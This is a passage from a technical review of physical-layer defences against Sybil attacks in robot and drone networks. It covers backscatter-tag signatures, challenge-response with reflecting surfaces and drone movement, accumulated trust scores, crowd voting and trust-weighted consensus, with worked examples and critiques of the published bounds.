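The methods described so far measure whatever channel the surroundings provide. A receiver can also change the channel on purpose, by switching small reflectors on its body, adjusting a reflecting panel or moving to another position, and then check whether the received signal changes as expected. This lets a robot with one antenna take several different measurements of the same sender, and lets a receiver set a test that an attacker cannot prepare for.

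### Reflecting tags on a robot

*Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes ScatterID, a Sybil detector for robots that have only one antenna and cannot stop to turn on the spot. The robot carries four backscatter tags, light, battery-free circuits that switch between absorbing and reflecting radio signals. When a neighbour transmits, the tags take turns reflecting its signal towards the robot's antenna.

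The strength of each reflection is proportional to

P_t / (d_t² d_r²)

where P_t is the transmit power, d_t the distance from the sender to the tag, and d_r the distance from the tag to the antenna. The tags sit 12 centimetres from the antenna, so d_r is fixed. In this formula d_t is an equivalent distance that includes the effect of multipath, so it varies with the sender's position in a different way for each tag.

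The robot builds a profile of each neighbour in four steps:

1. Each tag switches on and off in a known pattern. The robot finds the point in the received signal that best matches the pattern, which shows when each tag was reflecting.
2. For each tag, it subtracts the average signal without the reflection from the average with it. This removes reflections from the surroundings.
3. It treats the four results as a vector, called a signature, and divides the vector by its length. Doubling the transmit power doubles all four numbers, so the division cancels the change.
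4. It takes a new signature every 0.6 seconds. Ten signatures in a row form the profile, which reflects the neighbour's route over 6 seconds.

The robot then compares the profiles of each pair of names. The usual measure is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. All the numbers in a signature are positive, so the angles are small and different senders can look alike. ScatterID therefore subtracts the average signature of one profile from both vectors before measuring the angle.

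For example, suppose there are only two tags. A malicious robot's reflections measure 4 and 3 under one name, and 2 and 1.5 under another name at half the power. Both signatures become (0.8, 0.6). A legitimate robot's reflections of 3 and 4 become (0.6, 0.8), at a cosine distance of only 0.04 from the malicious robot's. If the first name's average signature is (0.7, 0.7), subtracting it leaves (0.1, −0.1) for the malicious robot and (−0.1, 0.1) for the legitimate one. These point in opposite directions, so the adjusted distance is 2, the largest possible. The malicious robot's two names still have a distance of zero.

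A logistic regression model converts the ten distances between two profiles into a probability that both profiles come from the same robot. The result depends on which profile supplies the average, so ScatterID calculates the probability both ways and rejects the two names only if both results are at least 0.5.

### Results in an office and on a rooftop

Huang and colleagues tested ScatterID with iRobot Create ground robots carrying software radios. The robots moved at 20 centimetres per second in a small office and on a rooftop with few walls.

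| Setting | Fake robots detected | Legitimate robots rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Office, 4.5 × 5.5 metres | 98.1% | 5.8% |
| Rooftop, 8 × 10 metres | 96.9% | 4.0% |
| Overall | 97.6% | 5.1% |

With the ordinary cosine distance, the system rejected more than 20% of legitimate robots. Dividing by the vector's length raised the detection rate by about 20 percentage points when attackers varied their power.

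The good rooftop result is a little surprising. If a sender is 3 metres away and its signal takes only the direct path, the tags' distances from it differ by at most 24 centimetres, so the power reaching them differs by at most 0.7 dB. Indoors, multipath can make the differences much larger. The rooftop had some walls and railings, and the robot's own body may also have affected the tags differently.

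The researchers split their recordings into training and test sets at random, so samples from the same run could appear in both, and the system might do worse in a new place. The prototype also needed a software radio and a separate control board for the tags, so it does not show that an ordinary robot radio could take these measurements.

ScatterID can follow moving senders because it compares the signatures of two names with each other, not with a stored reference. But it has to receive messages under both names at nearly the same time. A robot moving at 20 centimetres per second travels half a wavelength in 0.3 seconds, which may be enough to change its signature. An attacker might therefore avoid detection by leaving longer gaps between messages under different names.

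### Attackers that swap names

Several attackers can defeat this version of ScatterID by sharing a pool of invented names and swapping them between transmissions. Suppose two attackers share four names, and each sends under two of them at a time, chosen at random. Any two names then come from the same robot in only a third of transmissions. Over ten signatures, the two names match about three times, so their profiles look like they come from different robots.

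However, every invented name still shares a robot with one other name in each transmission. *Detecting Colluding Sybil Attackers in Robotic Networks using Backscatters* uses this fact. For each name and each transmission, the 2020 version of ScatterID finds the smallest distance to any other name. Even though its partner keeps changing, an invented name gets ten small values, while a legitimate robot usually gets larger ones. The system sorts the ten values and passes them to a random forest, a set of 30 decision trees that vote on whether the name is fake.

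The experiment used two legitimate robots, one robot with tags, and two attackers sharing four names. When the attackers colluded, the new version detected 53.7 percentage points more of the fake robots than the 2019 version, although neither was trained on data that included collusion. In the simpler attacks, it detected 1.3 percentage points fewer. Across all the attacks, it detected 96.1% of fake robots and rejected 5.7% of legitimate ones.

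This defence works only if each attacker uses at least two names at a time. If three attackers shared four names, two names in every transmission would have no second name from the same attacker to match. Larger teams could also cause more false alarms, because a legitimate robot with many neighbours is more likely to resemble one of them by chance. The experiment had only two legitimate robots, so it could not test this.

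### Random challenges

A receiver can also test a single identity by switching the channel to a random configuration (the challenge) and checking whether the channel it then measures (the response) matches its prediction. This is called challenge-response authentication, a term from cryptography, where a verifier sends a random number and only the holder of a secret key can compute the right reply.

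In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, the verifier first enrols the genuine sender by measuring its channel in several configurations and using the results to predict the channel in others. For each later message, the verifier picks a configuration at random before the sender transmits, and accepts the message if the measured channel is close enough to the prediction. A recording of the genuine sender's earlier signals is of little use to an attacker because the configuration has probably changed since.

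A reconfigurable intelligent surface is one way to change the channel. It is a panel of many small elements, each of which reflects the signal with an adjustable phase shift. The channel through the panel is

h = Σ c_n e^{jφ_n}

where c_n is the complex gain of the path through element n, and φ_n is the phase shift that the verifier sets. Because h is a sum with one unknown gain per element, a verifier can predict the channel for every setting after measuring about as many settings as there are elements.

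Suppose a panel has three elements with gains of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3, and the verifier can set each phase shift to 0° or 180°. Each element then adds or subtracts its gain, which gives eight settings. If the verifier measures only the amplitude, reversing all three signs makes no difference, so only four results are possible: 1.9, 1.3, 0.7 and 0.1. An attacker that can produce any amplitude but does not know the setting has a one in four chance of passing.

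Noise can raise this chance. If the verifier has to accept any amplitude within 0.4 of the prediction, an attacker can aim for 1.6 and pass whenever the expected value is 1.3 or 1.9, which gives it a one-in-two chance. Security therefore depends on how many configurations the verifier can tell apart, which may be fewer than the panel can produce.

If there are M equally likely configurations that the verifier can tell apart, and an attacker has to pass k independent challenges, its chance is 1/M^k:

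| Distinguishable configurations | One challenge | Two challenges | Three challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 64 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Repeating the test also increases false alarms. If the genuine sender fails each challenge 1% of the time, it will fail at least one of three about 3% of the time. The verifier can loosen its threshold to compensate, but then each of an attacker's guesses is more likely to succeed. The verifier should also limit failed attempts, since an attacker with a 1 in 64 chance of passing will on average get one message accepted for every 64 it sends.

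### Results with reflecting surfaces

A surface can help only if changing its settings affects the attacker's channel differently from the genuine sender's. *Security Analysis of RIS-Assisted Physical-Layer Authentication Over Multipath Channels* (Senigagliesi, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) studies a surface with a fixed setting and an attacker who knows every channel. It proves that an attacker with one antenna can exactly reproduce the genuine channel from another position if signals reach the surface by a single direct path, but not if they arrive by several paths.

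Random settings would not always solve this problem. Suppose the attacker and the genuine sender are both far from the surface and in the same direction from it, and each signal takes only the direct path. In the model that Senigagliesi and colleagues use, the attacker's gains c_n then equal the genuine sender's multiplied by one common factor. The attacker could therefore match the genuine channel at every setting by adjusting its power and phase once.

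Where the channels do differ, changing the settings at random seems to help. *Physical Layer Authentication With Colored RIS in Visible Light Communications* (Çetindere Vela, Vela and Tomasin, 2025) studied a surface of mirrors that reflect adjustable colours of light. The verifier compares the power received in each colour with the expected pattern. The study tested a fixed cycle of settings, a random setting that stayed the same, and two methods that kept choosing new random settings. Random settings gave better authentication than the cycle, especially when they kept changing.

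Random settings weaken the signal. In the three-element example, the best setting for communication gives an amplitude of 1.9, or a power of 3.61. Random settings give an average power of 1.45, which is 4 dB lower. A verifier could reserve random settings for messages it needs to authenticate, but switching back and forth takes time.

The panel is also extra equipment. *A Survey of Physical-layer Authentication Enhanced by Emerging Spatial Domain Technologies* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes reconfigurable surfaces as an emerging technology for future networks, whereas operators already use large antenna arrays in 5G. The panel suits stationary senders better than moving robots because, as Senigagliesi and colleagues note, the verifier must repeat enrolment whenever the genuine channel changes. For a robot at walking pace, that would be many times a second.

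### A drone that chooses where to listen

A drone can change its channel by moving. In *Energy-Based Optimization of Physical-Layer Challenge-Response Authentication with Drones*, Ardizzon, Salvaterra and colleagues (2024) simulated a drone that receives messages from a stationary sender on the ground. During enrolment, the drone maps how much the signal weakens on its way to each of 2,500 positions in a 50-metre square. Before each later message, it picks a level of signal loss at random and flies to a position with that level. It accepts the message if the measured loss is close enough to the expected loss.

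This method compares signal loss averaged over small-scale multipath, which varies much more slowly over space than the detailed channel. The drone therefore does not have to return to exactly the same spot. The price is that each challenge has few distinguishable answers. If the losses on the map span r decibels and the false-alarm rate is P_fa, the missed-detection rate is

P_md = w/r − w²/(2r²), with w = −ln P_fa

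where w is the width, in decibels, of the range of losses that the drone accepts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, w is 4.6 dB. With a map that spans 20 dB, an attacker passes 20% of the time, and with 40 dB it passes 11% of the time.

The formula assumes that the attacker guesses evenly over the whole range. An attacker can do slightly better by avoiding the low end, where part of the accepted range lies off the map. Its chance of passing is then w/r, or 23% for a 20 dB map, as if the drone had only about four distinguishable positions. One challenge is therefore not enough for an important command.

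Flying also takes energy. In the researchers' model, the drone consumes about 309 joules per second, so moving 10 metres at 5 metres per second takes about 620 joules. Many positions have the same signal loss, so the drone can choose a convenient one. Flying to the nearest suitable position works at first, but the drone uses less energy in the long run if it moves to an area where positions with each level of loss are close together. A simple rule that favours areas with varied losses did nearly as well as the best plan the researchers could calculate.

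### A drone that proves itself by moving

*Challenge-Response to Authenticate Drone Communications* (Piana, Ardizzon and Tomasin, 2024) reverses the roles. A receiver on the ground secretly tells the genuine drone to transmit from a series of positions, and compares the strength of each transmission with a map made during enrolment. Most simulations used 225 positions in a 420-metre square at a height of 50 metres.

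If the receiver chooses these positions uniformly at random and many of them have similar signal strengths, an attacker can aim for that strength and pass for any of them. The researchers therefore treat the choice as a game in which the receiver tries to minimise missed detections and the attacker tries to maximise them. They calculate a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. The receiver's strategy is a set of probabilities for choosing each position. It performed better than uniform choice, which was especially weak against an attacker that knew the receiver was using it.

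The missed-detection rate fell exponentially with the number of positions visited. With three positions visited, both error rates were about one in a thousand. The map had 225 positions, but the simple formula gives the same error rates for only about ten distinguishable configurations. Adding positions to the map helped at first, but the benefit levelled off because positions close together have similar obstacles and therefore similar signal strengths. Detection was better in cities than in the countryside because buildings make signal strength vary more from place to place. It was slightly worse at greater heights.

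Two drones could also share the work, which saves time. With one at 30 metres and the other at 70, a single round had about a tenth as many missed detections as with one drone.

These moves would be slow, because a drone flying between two positions chosen uniformly at random from the square would travel more than 200 metres on average, which takes over 20 seconds at 10 metres per second. Piana and colleagues reduced the distance by choosing, from all the equally secure strategies, one that required less flying, but the drone still has to repeat the procedure for each message it authenticates. They motivate the method partly by the energy that cryptography uses, but flying to several positions almost certainly uses far more energy than computing a cryptographic tag. The method seems practical only for occasional messages, or for drones that have to move around anyway.

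Neither drone method has field results behind it. The simulations include obstacles and fading, but they assume that the map remains accurate after enrolment.

### Keeping the configuration secret

Challenge-response authentication fails if the attacker learns the configuration early enough to adapt its signal. Ardizzon and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the drone's position until the message arrives. But an attacker with a copy of the map could locate the drone with a camera and look up the expected signal loss. A verifier that uses a reflecting surface can make the configuration harder to learn in time by choosing a new setting for every message and applying it as late as possible. *Hybrid Channel- and Coding-Based Challenge-Response Physical-Layer Authentication* (2025) adds a secret key, which the sender transmits in a code designed to conceal it from eavesdroppers.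 An attacker that learns the setting would still need the key.

When the sender itself has to move, the receiver must also tell it where to go. Piana and colleagues suggest encrypting only the drone's starting position and announcing each later move publicly. An attacker that locates the drone once can work out all its later positions. Encrypting the whole route prevents this, but an attacker that can follow the drone may still be able to copy its movements. Encryption also requires a shared key, and anyone who steals the key can fly the same route.

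ScatterID does not use a secret challenge, but it has a similar weakness. Dividing by the signature's length cancels the transmit power only if the power stays constant through all four tags' turns. An attacker that knew the timing could change its power between turns to give each name a different signature. Even random changes might make its names look unrelated. The robot could probably detect this by checking whether the direct signal's strength changed during the tags' turns. The reported power attacks changed the power only between transmissions, so they did not test this.

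## Combining scores over time and across robots

A single confidence score is often wrong, whichever measurement it comes from. In *Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing with Malicious Robots*, Cavorsi, Akgün and colleagues (2023) computed scores from the radio signals of robots under a Sybil attack and rounded each score to 0 or 1. Legitimate robots scored 1 in 83.5% of cases, and malicious robots did so in 16.9%. A robot that judged each neighbour on one message would therefore be wrong about one time in six. It would accept all of nine legitimate neighbours only about 20% of the time.

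A robot can reduce these errors by collecting more messages before it decides, by asking other robots, or by doing both.

### Accumulated trust

Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, have each robot keep a running sum for every neighbour:

β_ij(t) = Σ (α_ij(k) − 1/2), for k = 0 to t

- α_ij(k) is the score that robot i computes for message k from robot j.
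- β_ij(t) is the accumulated trust after message t. Numbering starts at 0, so the sum covers t + 1 messages.

Robot i trusts robot j while the sum is at least zero and ignores j's data otherwise. A score of 1/2 carries no information and leaves the sum unchanged. Suppose a malicious neighbour's first four messages score 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The sum goes from 0.1 to −0.2, −0.3 and −0.7, so robot i trusts this neighbour after the first message and rejects it from the second message on. Robot i would trust the neighbour again if enough high scores brought the sum back to zero.

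The robot can use this rule without knowing how the scores are distributed, as long as they average above 1/2 for legitimate neighbours and below 1/2 for malicious ones. If legitimate neighbours averaged 0.9 and malicious ones 0.6, the robot would end up trusting both, but it could fix this by subtracting 0.75 instead of 1/2.

The requirement applies to each neighbour separately. A legitimate robot's scores may average below 1/2 while it stays in line with an attacker, and more messages would then only reinforce the wrong classification.

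### How many messages a robot needs

Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a sum of independent random numbers is far from its expected value. For n numbers between 0 and 1, the probability that the sum is at least s below its expected value is at most exp(−2s²/n).

Let d be the distance between a neighbour's average score and 1/2. After t + 1 messages from a legitimate neighbour, the expected value of β is (t + 1)d. The robot wrongly rejects the neighbour only if β is negative, which means that the scores have fallen short by more than (t + 1)d. Substituting s = (t + 1)d and n = t + 1 gives

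P(error) ≤ exp(−2(t + 1)d²)

The same bound holds for wrongly trusting a malicious neighbour whose average is d below 1/2.

The robot needs ln(100)/(2d²) messages to bring the bound down to 1%. That is 26 messages at d = 0.3 and 231 at d = 0.1, so scores that are a third as informative require about nine times as many messages.

If ten robots all hear each other, each judges nine neighbours, so the team has 90 links to judge correctly. The probability of at least one error is no more than the sum of the 90 separate error probabilities, a rule called the union bound. Keeping that sum below 1% means keeping each link's error probability below one in 9,000, which takes 51 messages per link at d = 0.3. That is only about twice as many as a single link needs for a 1% error probability, because the number of messages grows with the logarithm of the number of links.

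If some links are much worse than others, they largely determine how many messages the team needs. If one link has d = 0.1 and the other 89 have d = 0.3, the team needs 231 messages, by which time the 89 better links add almost nothing to the total error. *Fast Distributed Algorithm for Aggregative Games in Malicious Environment* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the time to correct classification depends mainly on the weakest pair of neighbours. When many links are equally weak, this time must also depend on the number of participants, because each weak link is another chance of an error, although the paper describes the time as independent of that number.

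Hoeffding's bound is conservative. For the rounded scores that Cavorsi and colleagues measured, it requires 22 messages, but an exact calculation gives an error below 1% after nine. Both figures assume that the scores are independent, which Yemini and colleagues acknowledge may not be true if the robots and their surroundings stay perfectly still.

Each message in these calculations also stands for a complete score. In the 2015 robot system, a server had to turn on the spot to compute each score, so 26 scores for a neighbour would take 26 turns.

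### Why the errors stop, and why no robot can tell when

Yemini and colleagues also prove that, with probability 1, there is a finite time after which every legitimate robot classifies all its neighbours correctly. For one neighbour, adding up the error bounds over all times gives a finite total, because each bound is a constant fraction of the one before:

exp(−2d²) / (1 − exp(−2d²))

At d = 0.3 this is about 5.1. The sum of the probabilities of being wrong after each message is the expected number of wrong verdicts, so on average the robot is wrong at most about five times, however long it keeps listening. A count with a finite average is finite with probability 1, so the errors eventually stop. This is the Borel–Cantelli lemma. A team has finitely many links, so its errors also eventually stop. If the error probabilities shrank only in proportion to 1/t, their sum would be infinite and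 the argument would fail.

A robot cannot know at the time that a misclassification is its last, because scores it has not yet received could cause another. If a legitimate neighbour's accumulated trust is 3, seven scores of 0 in a row would make it negative. Such a run is very unlikely but always possible. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2025) uses the same running sum and lists the time of the last misclassification among the quantities that are unknown in practice.

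An engineer can still limit the probability of any error after a chosen time by adding up the bounds from that time on. For one neighbour at d = 0.3, the robot is 99% likely to be right after 26 messages, and 99% likely to be right and stay right after 36. For the team with 90 links, these numbers are 51 and 61. The calculations require a value for d, which the robots may not know either.

### When the score distributions are known

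If a robot knows how probable each score is for legitimate and for malicious neighbours, it can add up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios instead:

S_ij(t) = Σ log [ p(α_ij(k) | legitimate) / p(α_ij(k) | malicious) ], for k = 0 to t

Scores that are much more probable for one kind of neighbour then count for more. For independent scores, this is the likelihood ratio test applied to all the messages together, so its detection rate is at least as high as the plain sum's at the same false-alarm rate.

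The gain over the plain sum depends on how the scores are distributed. With the rounded scores from Cavorsi and colleagues, a score of 1 adds 1.60 to the log-likelihood sum and a score of 0 subtracts 1.62, so the result is almost a rescaled version of the plain sum. The simulations by Yemini and colleagues drew scores uniformly from an interval 0.6 wide, centred on 0.55 for legitimate robots and 0.45 for malicious ones. A score above 0.75 can therefore only come from a legitimate robot, and one below 0.25 only from a malicious one. Scores in between are equally probable for both, so they add nothing to the log-likelihood sum but add noise to the plain sum.

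The table gives the number of messages needed to keep each kind of error below 1%. Bennett's inequality is a tighter bound that also uses the variance of the scores, and Yemini and colleagues use an improved version of it.

| Width of the interval | Plain sum, Hoeffding's bound | Plain sum, Bennett's bound | Plain sum, actual | Log-likelihood sum, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 922 | 48 | 7 | 7 |
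| 0.4 | 922 | 95 | 29 | 17 |
| 0.6 | 922 | 162 | 65 | 26 |

The log-likelihood sum is also more sensitive to a single unexpected score. In this example, one score of 0.24 from a legitimate neighbour would permanently exclude it, because the assumed distribution gives that score zero probability. The same score would lower the plain sum by only 0.26. Since the scores of malicious neighbours depend partly on the attacker, the plain sum seems safer unless both distributions are well established.

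The log-likelihood sum also shows when the evidence is strong enough to decide. With the measured scores, receiving three more 1s than 0s raises even odds to about 120 to 1. A robot that waits until either value leads by three is wrong less than 1% of the time and needs four or five messages on average, compared with nine when the number of messages is fixed.

Until then, the neighbour is neither trusted nor rejected. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) classifies such robots as "suspect" and keeps them in its plans while gathering more evidence. That evidence comes from how reliable the robots' reported positions and task performance are, not from radio channels.

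### Voting on who is genuine

Robots can decide sooner if they share what they have learned. The FindSpoofedRobots algorithm in *Crowd Vetting* has three steps:

1. **Interim opinions.** Every robot broadcasts for r rounds, where a round is the time it takes each robot to send one message to its neighbours. Each receiver adds up its scores and provisionally trusts every neighbour with an average of at least 1/2. This is the same rule as β ≥ 0.
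2. **Exchange.** Each robot broadcasts its list of interim opinions.
3. **Final vote.** To judge robot j, robot i counts the opinions of j held by the robots that i provisionally trusts, including its own. It trusts j if at least as many are in favour as against.

Suppose robots 1 to 4 are legitimate, robot 5 is malicious and name 6 is one of its inventions. Robot 1 has correctly rejected robot 5 but wrongly trusts name 6, and robot 4 wrongly rejects robot 3. Robot 1 counts these votes:

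| Voter | On 2 | On 3 | On 4 | On 5 | On 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | trust | trust | trust | reject | trust |
| Robot 2 | trust | trust | trust | reject | reject |
| Robot 3 | trust | trust | trust | reject | reject |
| Robot 4 | trust | reject | trust | reject | reject |
| Name 6 | reject | reject | reject | trust | trust |
| Votes for and against | 4–1 | 3–2 | 4–1 | 1–4 | 2–3 |

The vote corrects robot 1's error about name 6, and robot 4's error about robot 3 does no harm. But if robot 1 had provisionally trusted robot 5 as well, the votes on 5 and 6 would have been tied at 3–3, and both would have passed. Most of the interim opinions, though not all, therefore have to be right.

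A vote reduces errors quickly. If nine legitimate voters are each independently wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only 0.09% of the time. At d = 0.3, a single robot would reach an error bound of 10% after 13 rounds but would need 39 to reach 0.09%. A vote may also correct errors that more messages would not. For example, one robot may misjudge a legitimate robot that is in line with an attacker from its position but not from the other robots' positions.

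### How many malicious robots the vote can withstand

*Crowd Vetting* distinguishes malicious robots that invent names, the names they invent, and hidden adversaries, which use only their own name. Hidden adversaries get high scores because their signals look legitimate, so they remain trusted and can vote dishonestly. The algorithm is designed to identify only the invented names and the robots that invent them.

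Adversaries may far outnumber the legitimate robots, since the interim opinions exclude most of them from voting. The limit applies to hidden adversaries. For every legitimate robot i and neighbour j, the group made up of i, j and their common neighbours must contain more legitimate robots than hidden adversaries, and τ is the smallest margin for any such pair.

The vote in *Crowd Vetting* requires that hidden adversaries not be in the majority. Robot i doesn't need this condition if it ignores the vote, because it hears j directly, and the paper's bound for a single robot shows that it can classify j from its own scores if it collects enough of them. The paper's argument that a hidden majority would leave robot i only able to guess about j, whatever algorithm it used, is therefore too strong.

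If τ is positive, a robot's final opinions are all correct with probability at least 1 − δ from round r* on, where

r* = log(2·l·n / (δε²τ)) / (τε²) + log(2e^e·D / τ) / ε²

rounded up, plus one.

- l is the number of legitimate robots and n the number of all names.
- ε is the least distance of any average score from 1/2.
- D is the largest number of neighbours that any legitimate robot has.

A larger τ reduces the number of rounds because more honest voters can outvote an error. If every group in a fully connected team grows by the same factor, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays constant. If robots do not share opinions, the number of rounds they need grows with the logarithm of n.

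A simulation with ε = 1/3 shows the difference. For every ten legitimate robots, there were five hidden adversaries and 100 invented names or robots behind those names. The table gives the number of rounds needed for at least a 50% chance that all the opinions were correct.

| Legitimate robots | All names | Rounds without sharing | Rounds with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 22 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,150 | 32 | 7 |
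| 1,000 | 11,500 | 43 | 6 |

The formula is much more conservative, giving 77 rounds for the smallest team and 61 for the largest. Robots usually do not know τ or ε, so in *Crowd Vetting* they repeat the algorithm, doubling the number of rounds each time, and adopt each new result.

### Robots that move or are out of range

In *Crowd Vetting*, each robot always has the same neighbours. *Dynamic Crowd Vetting* (Cavorsi, Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues, 2023) extends the vote to robots that move between sites and can measure each other only when they meet. In the first phase, each robot collects scores and, by default, distrusts any robot it has not met often enough. In the second phase, it keeps moving, gathers opinions from the trusted robots it meets and adopts the majority opinion.

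With 100 legitimate robots, the proof assumes that each of them rejects at most 20 legitimate robots by mistake, trusts at most 20 malicious ones, and misses at most 10 legitimate robots in the second phase. It also assumes that at most 20 legitimate robots misjudge any given robot. That leaves at least 100 − 20 − 20 − 10 = 50 correct votes against at most 20 + 20 = 40 wrong ones.

In simulations with 4 to 128 robots, half of them malicious, the vote took fewer time steps than separate judgements on all four site layouts, and the gap widened as the team grew. Each simulation stopped as soon as all the opinions were correct. Real robots would not know when to stop, because they would have no true list to check their opinions against.

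Robots can also use shared opinions to judge robots that are out of range. In *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems* (2022), each robot judges the neighbours it hears by their accumulated trust and relies on trusted neighbours for its opinion of everyone else. Every robot starts by trusting the whole team. *Fast Distributed Optimization over Directed Graphs under Malicious Attacks using Trust* (2024) says that these opinions converge to the robots' true trustworthiness, but this requires the scores to eventually expose every malicious neighbour. An undetected adversary would stay trusted and could keep passing on false opinions about robots farther away.

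## Using the scores in joint decisions by robots

When robots act on each other's messages, they can weight each robot's influence by its confidence score or ignore every robot that scores below a threshold. Gil and colleagues recommend weighting for tasks where influence can take any value, such as choosing a position close to several clients. Exclusion suits yes-or-no tasks, such as a delivery drone deciding whether to visit a client, because flying halfway there is no better than staying at the depot.

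They also argue that weighting limits the harm from a wrong score, whereas a small change in a score near a threshold can reverse a decision. Suppose a server on a 10-metre line moves to the average of its clients' reported positions. Two legitimate clients are at 2 and 4 metres, so the ideal position is 3 metres. An attacker invents six clients at 9 metres, and each receives a score of 0.05.

| Rule | Server's position if both legitimate clients score 0.95 | Server's position if the client at 4 metres scores 0.45 |
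|---|---|---|
| No scores | 7.5 m | 7.5 m |
| Weight by score | 3.8 m | 3.8 m |
| Exclude below 0.5 | 3.0 m | 2.0 m |

The low score hardly affects the weighted average, but exclusion moves the server a metre and leaves one client out. Small weights add up, however, so with 60 invented clients instead of six, weighting would put the server at 6.7 metres, while exclusion would still put it at 3.0. Weighting is therefore safe against a Sybil attack only if the invented clients' scores are very close to 0.

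### Coverage and delivery

Gil and colleagues tested weighting on coverage, where several servers spread out to stay close to their clients. Each client adds a peak to an importance function over the area:

ρ(q) = Σ α_i exp(−‖q − p_i‖²/2)

Here q is any point in the area, p_i is the position that client i reports, and α_i is that client's score. Each server takes the region closer to it than to any other server and moves to that region's centre of importance. The servers compute the scores once, at the start.

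The experiment used two quadrotors and three randomly placed clients in an 8-by-10-metre room. In one layout, two clients were legitimate and the third was an attacker that reported six positions. Over 12 runs, the quadrotors' maximum distance from the ideal position averaged 3.77 metres without protection and 0.02 metres with the scores. An error of 2 centimetres suggests that the invented clients scored almost zero. If so, a threshold would probably have worked just as well.

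They also derive a limit on this error. If the scores of invented clients average at most a and those of legitimate clients average at least 1 − a, each server should end up within aD of its ideal position, where D is the size of the area. The example above contradicts this. With a = 0.05 and D = 10 metres, the limit is 0.5 metres, but weighting leaves the server 0.8 metres away. The proof does not account for the number of clients in each group. In examples like this one, the limit holds only if invented clients do not outnumber legitimate ones. The value of a also comes from the unproved score bounds discussed earlier.

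The delivery experiment from the background section used exclusion with a threshold of 0.5. The table gives the average path length over ten random layouts.

| Method | Average path |
|---|---|
| Visit every reported position | 41.78 m |
| Exclude by received power | 20.92 m |
| Exclude by confidence score | 12.05 m |
| Perfect knowledge | 10.91 m |

Using the confidence score made the path about 10% longer than ideal, and using received power made it 92% longer. Path length is an incomplete measure, though, because wrongly skipping a legitimate client shortens the path. The accompanying theorem bounds the expected difference in path length for a suitable threshold. Its proof shows that such a threshold exists for each client separately, but not that a single threshold works for all of them.

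### Agreeing on a value

Coverage and delivery rely on honest servers. A team without servers can use consensus, in which each robot repeatedly averages its value with its neighbours' values until they all agree, for example on a common speed or a meeting point.

A single malicious robot can control a joint decision by always sending the same number, because the others gradually move to that number. According to a classical result dating back to Dolev's work in 1982, legitimate robots can always agree only if the malicious ones number less than half of the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of separate routes, with no intermediate robots in common, between any two robots. If attackers control half of the routes between two robots, they can deliver a false version of every message on those routes, and the receiver cannot tell from the data which version is true.

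Channel measurements provide evidence from outside the data. Yemini and colleagues use this evidence in the update

x_i(t+1) = w_ii(t) x_i(t) + Σ w_ij(t) x_j(t)

- x_i(t) is robot i's value in round t.
- w_ij(t), the weight of neighbour j, is 1/max(κ, n_i(t) + 1) if robot i trusts j, and 0 otherwise.
- n_i(t) is the number of neighbours that robot i trusts, meaning that their accumulated trust is at least zero.
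- κ is a constant that caps the weight of any one neighbour at 1/κ.
- w_ii(t) is whatever remains, so that the weights add up to 1.

This rule excludes neighbours instead of weighting them by score, even though consensus is a continuous task. A neighbour with an accumulated trust of 0.1 therefore counts as much as one with 10.

Yemini and colleagues prove that the legitimate robots reach agreement with probability 1, however many malicious robots there are. The proof assumes that the legitimate robots form a connected network among themselves and that the scores meet the conditions in the previous section, which ensure that misclassifications eventually stop. After that, the legitimate robots reach agreement by ordinary averaging among themselves. The agreed value may still be wrong, because malicious values may have entered the average before the misclassifications stopped.

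### A network of three robots and an attacker

Suppose robots A, B and C stand in a line, so that A and C each hear B but not each other. Their values are 1, 2 and 6, which average 3. A malicious robot, M, is in range of all three and always sends 10. Only two separate routes join A and C, one through B and one through M, so the classical limit allows no malicious robots.

With κ = 4, every trusted neighbour has a weight of 1/4. If all classifications are correct, A's next value is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.25. B moves to 2.75 and C to 5. The average is still 3, and after 12 rounds all three robots are within 0.1 of it.

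The table shows the effect of mistakes in the first round, assuming that every later classification is correct.

| Mistake in the first round | A | B | C | Value finally agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 2.75 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| B trusts M | 1.25 | 4.75 | 5.00 | 3.67 |
| All three trust M | 3.50 | 4.75 | 6.00 | 4.75 |
| A rejects B | 1.00 | 2.75 | 5.00 | 2.92 |

A single mistake causes a lasting error because later rounds preserve the new average. Rejecting a legitimate robot changes the result, but it cannot take the robots outside the range of their own initial values. Trusting M can take them outside that range, and if all three trusted it forever, they would end up at 10.

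### Waiting before averaging

Robots can reduce this error by collecting scores before they start to average. Suppose each robot waits until it has T₀ scores for every neighbour. By the bounds in the previous section, the probability of any misclassification from then on is at most

p = L² e^{−2T₀d²} / (1 − e^{−2d²}) + LM e^{−2T₀c²} / (1 − e^{−2c²})

L and M are the numbers of legitimate and malicious robots, and d and c are the respective distances of their average scores from 1/2. If no robot is misclassified, the robots reach exactly the value they would have reached without an attack. In the example, with d = c = 0.3, waiting for 50 scores brings p below 1%.

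Yemini and colleagues also limit the size of the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, it should be no more than

Δ = (2η/δ)(p + q/κ)

where η is the largest absolute value that any robot may send and q is the second term of p. (Their own derivation gives 2p in place of p.) This adds nothing to the bound on p. Two values between −η and η can never differ by more than 2η, so Δ is informative only if it is below 2η, which requires δ to be greater than p. In that case the error is already zero with probability at least 1 − δ. In practice, an engineer can choose T₀ from p alone.

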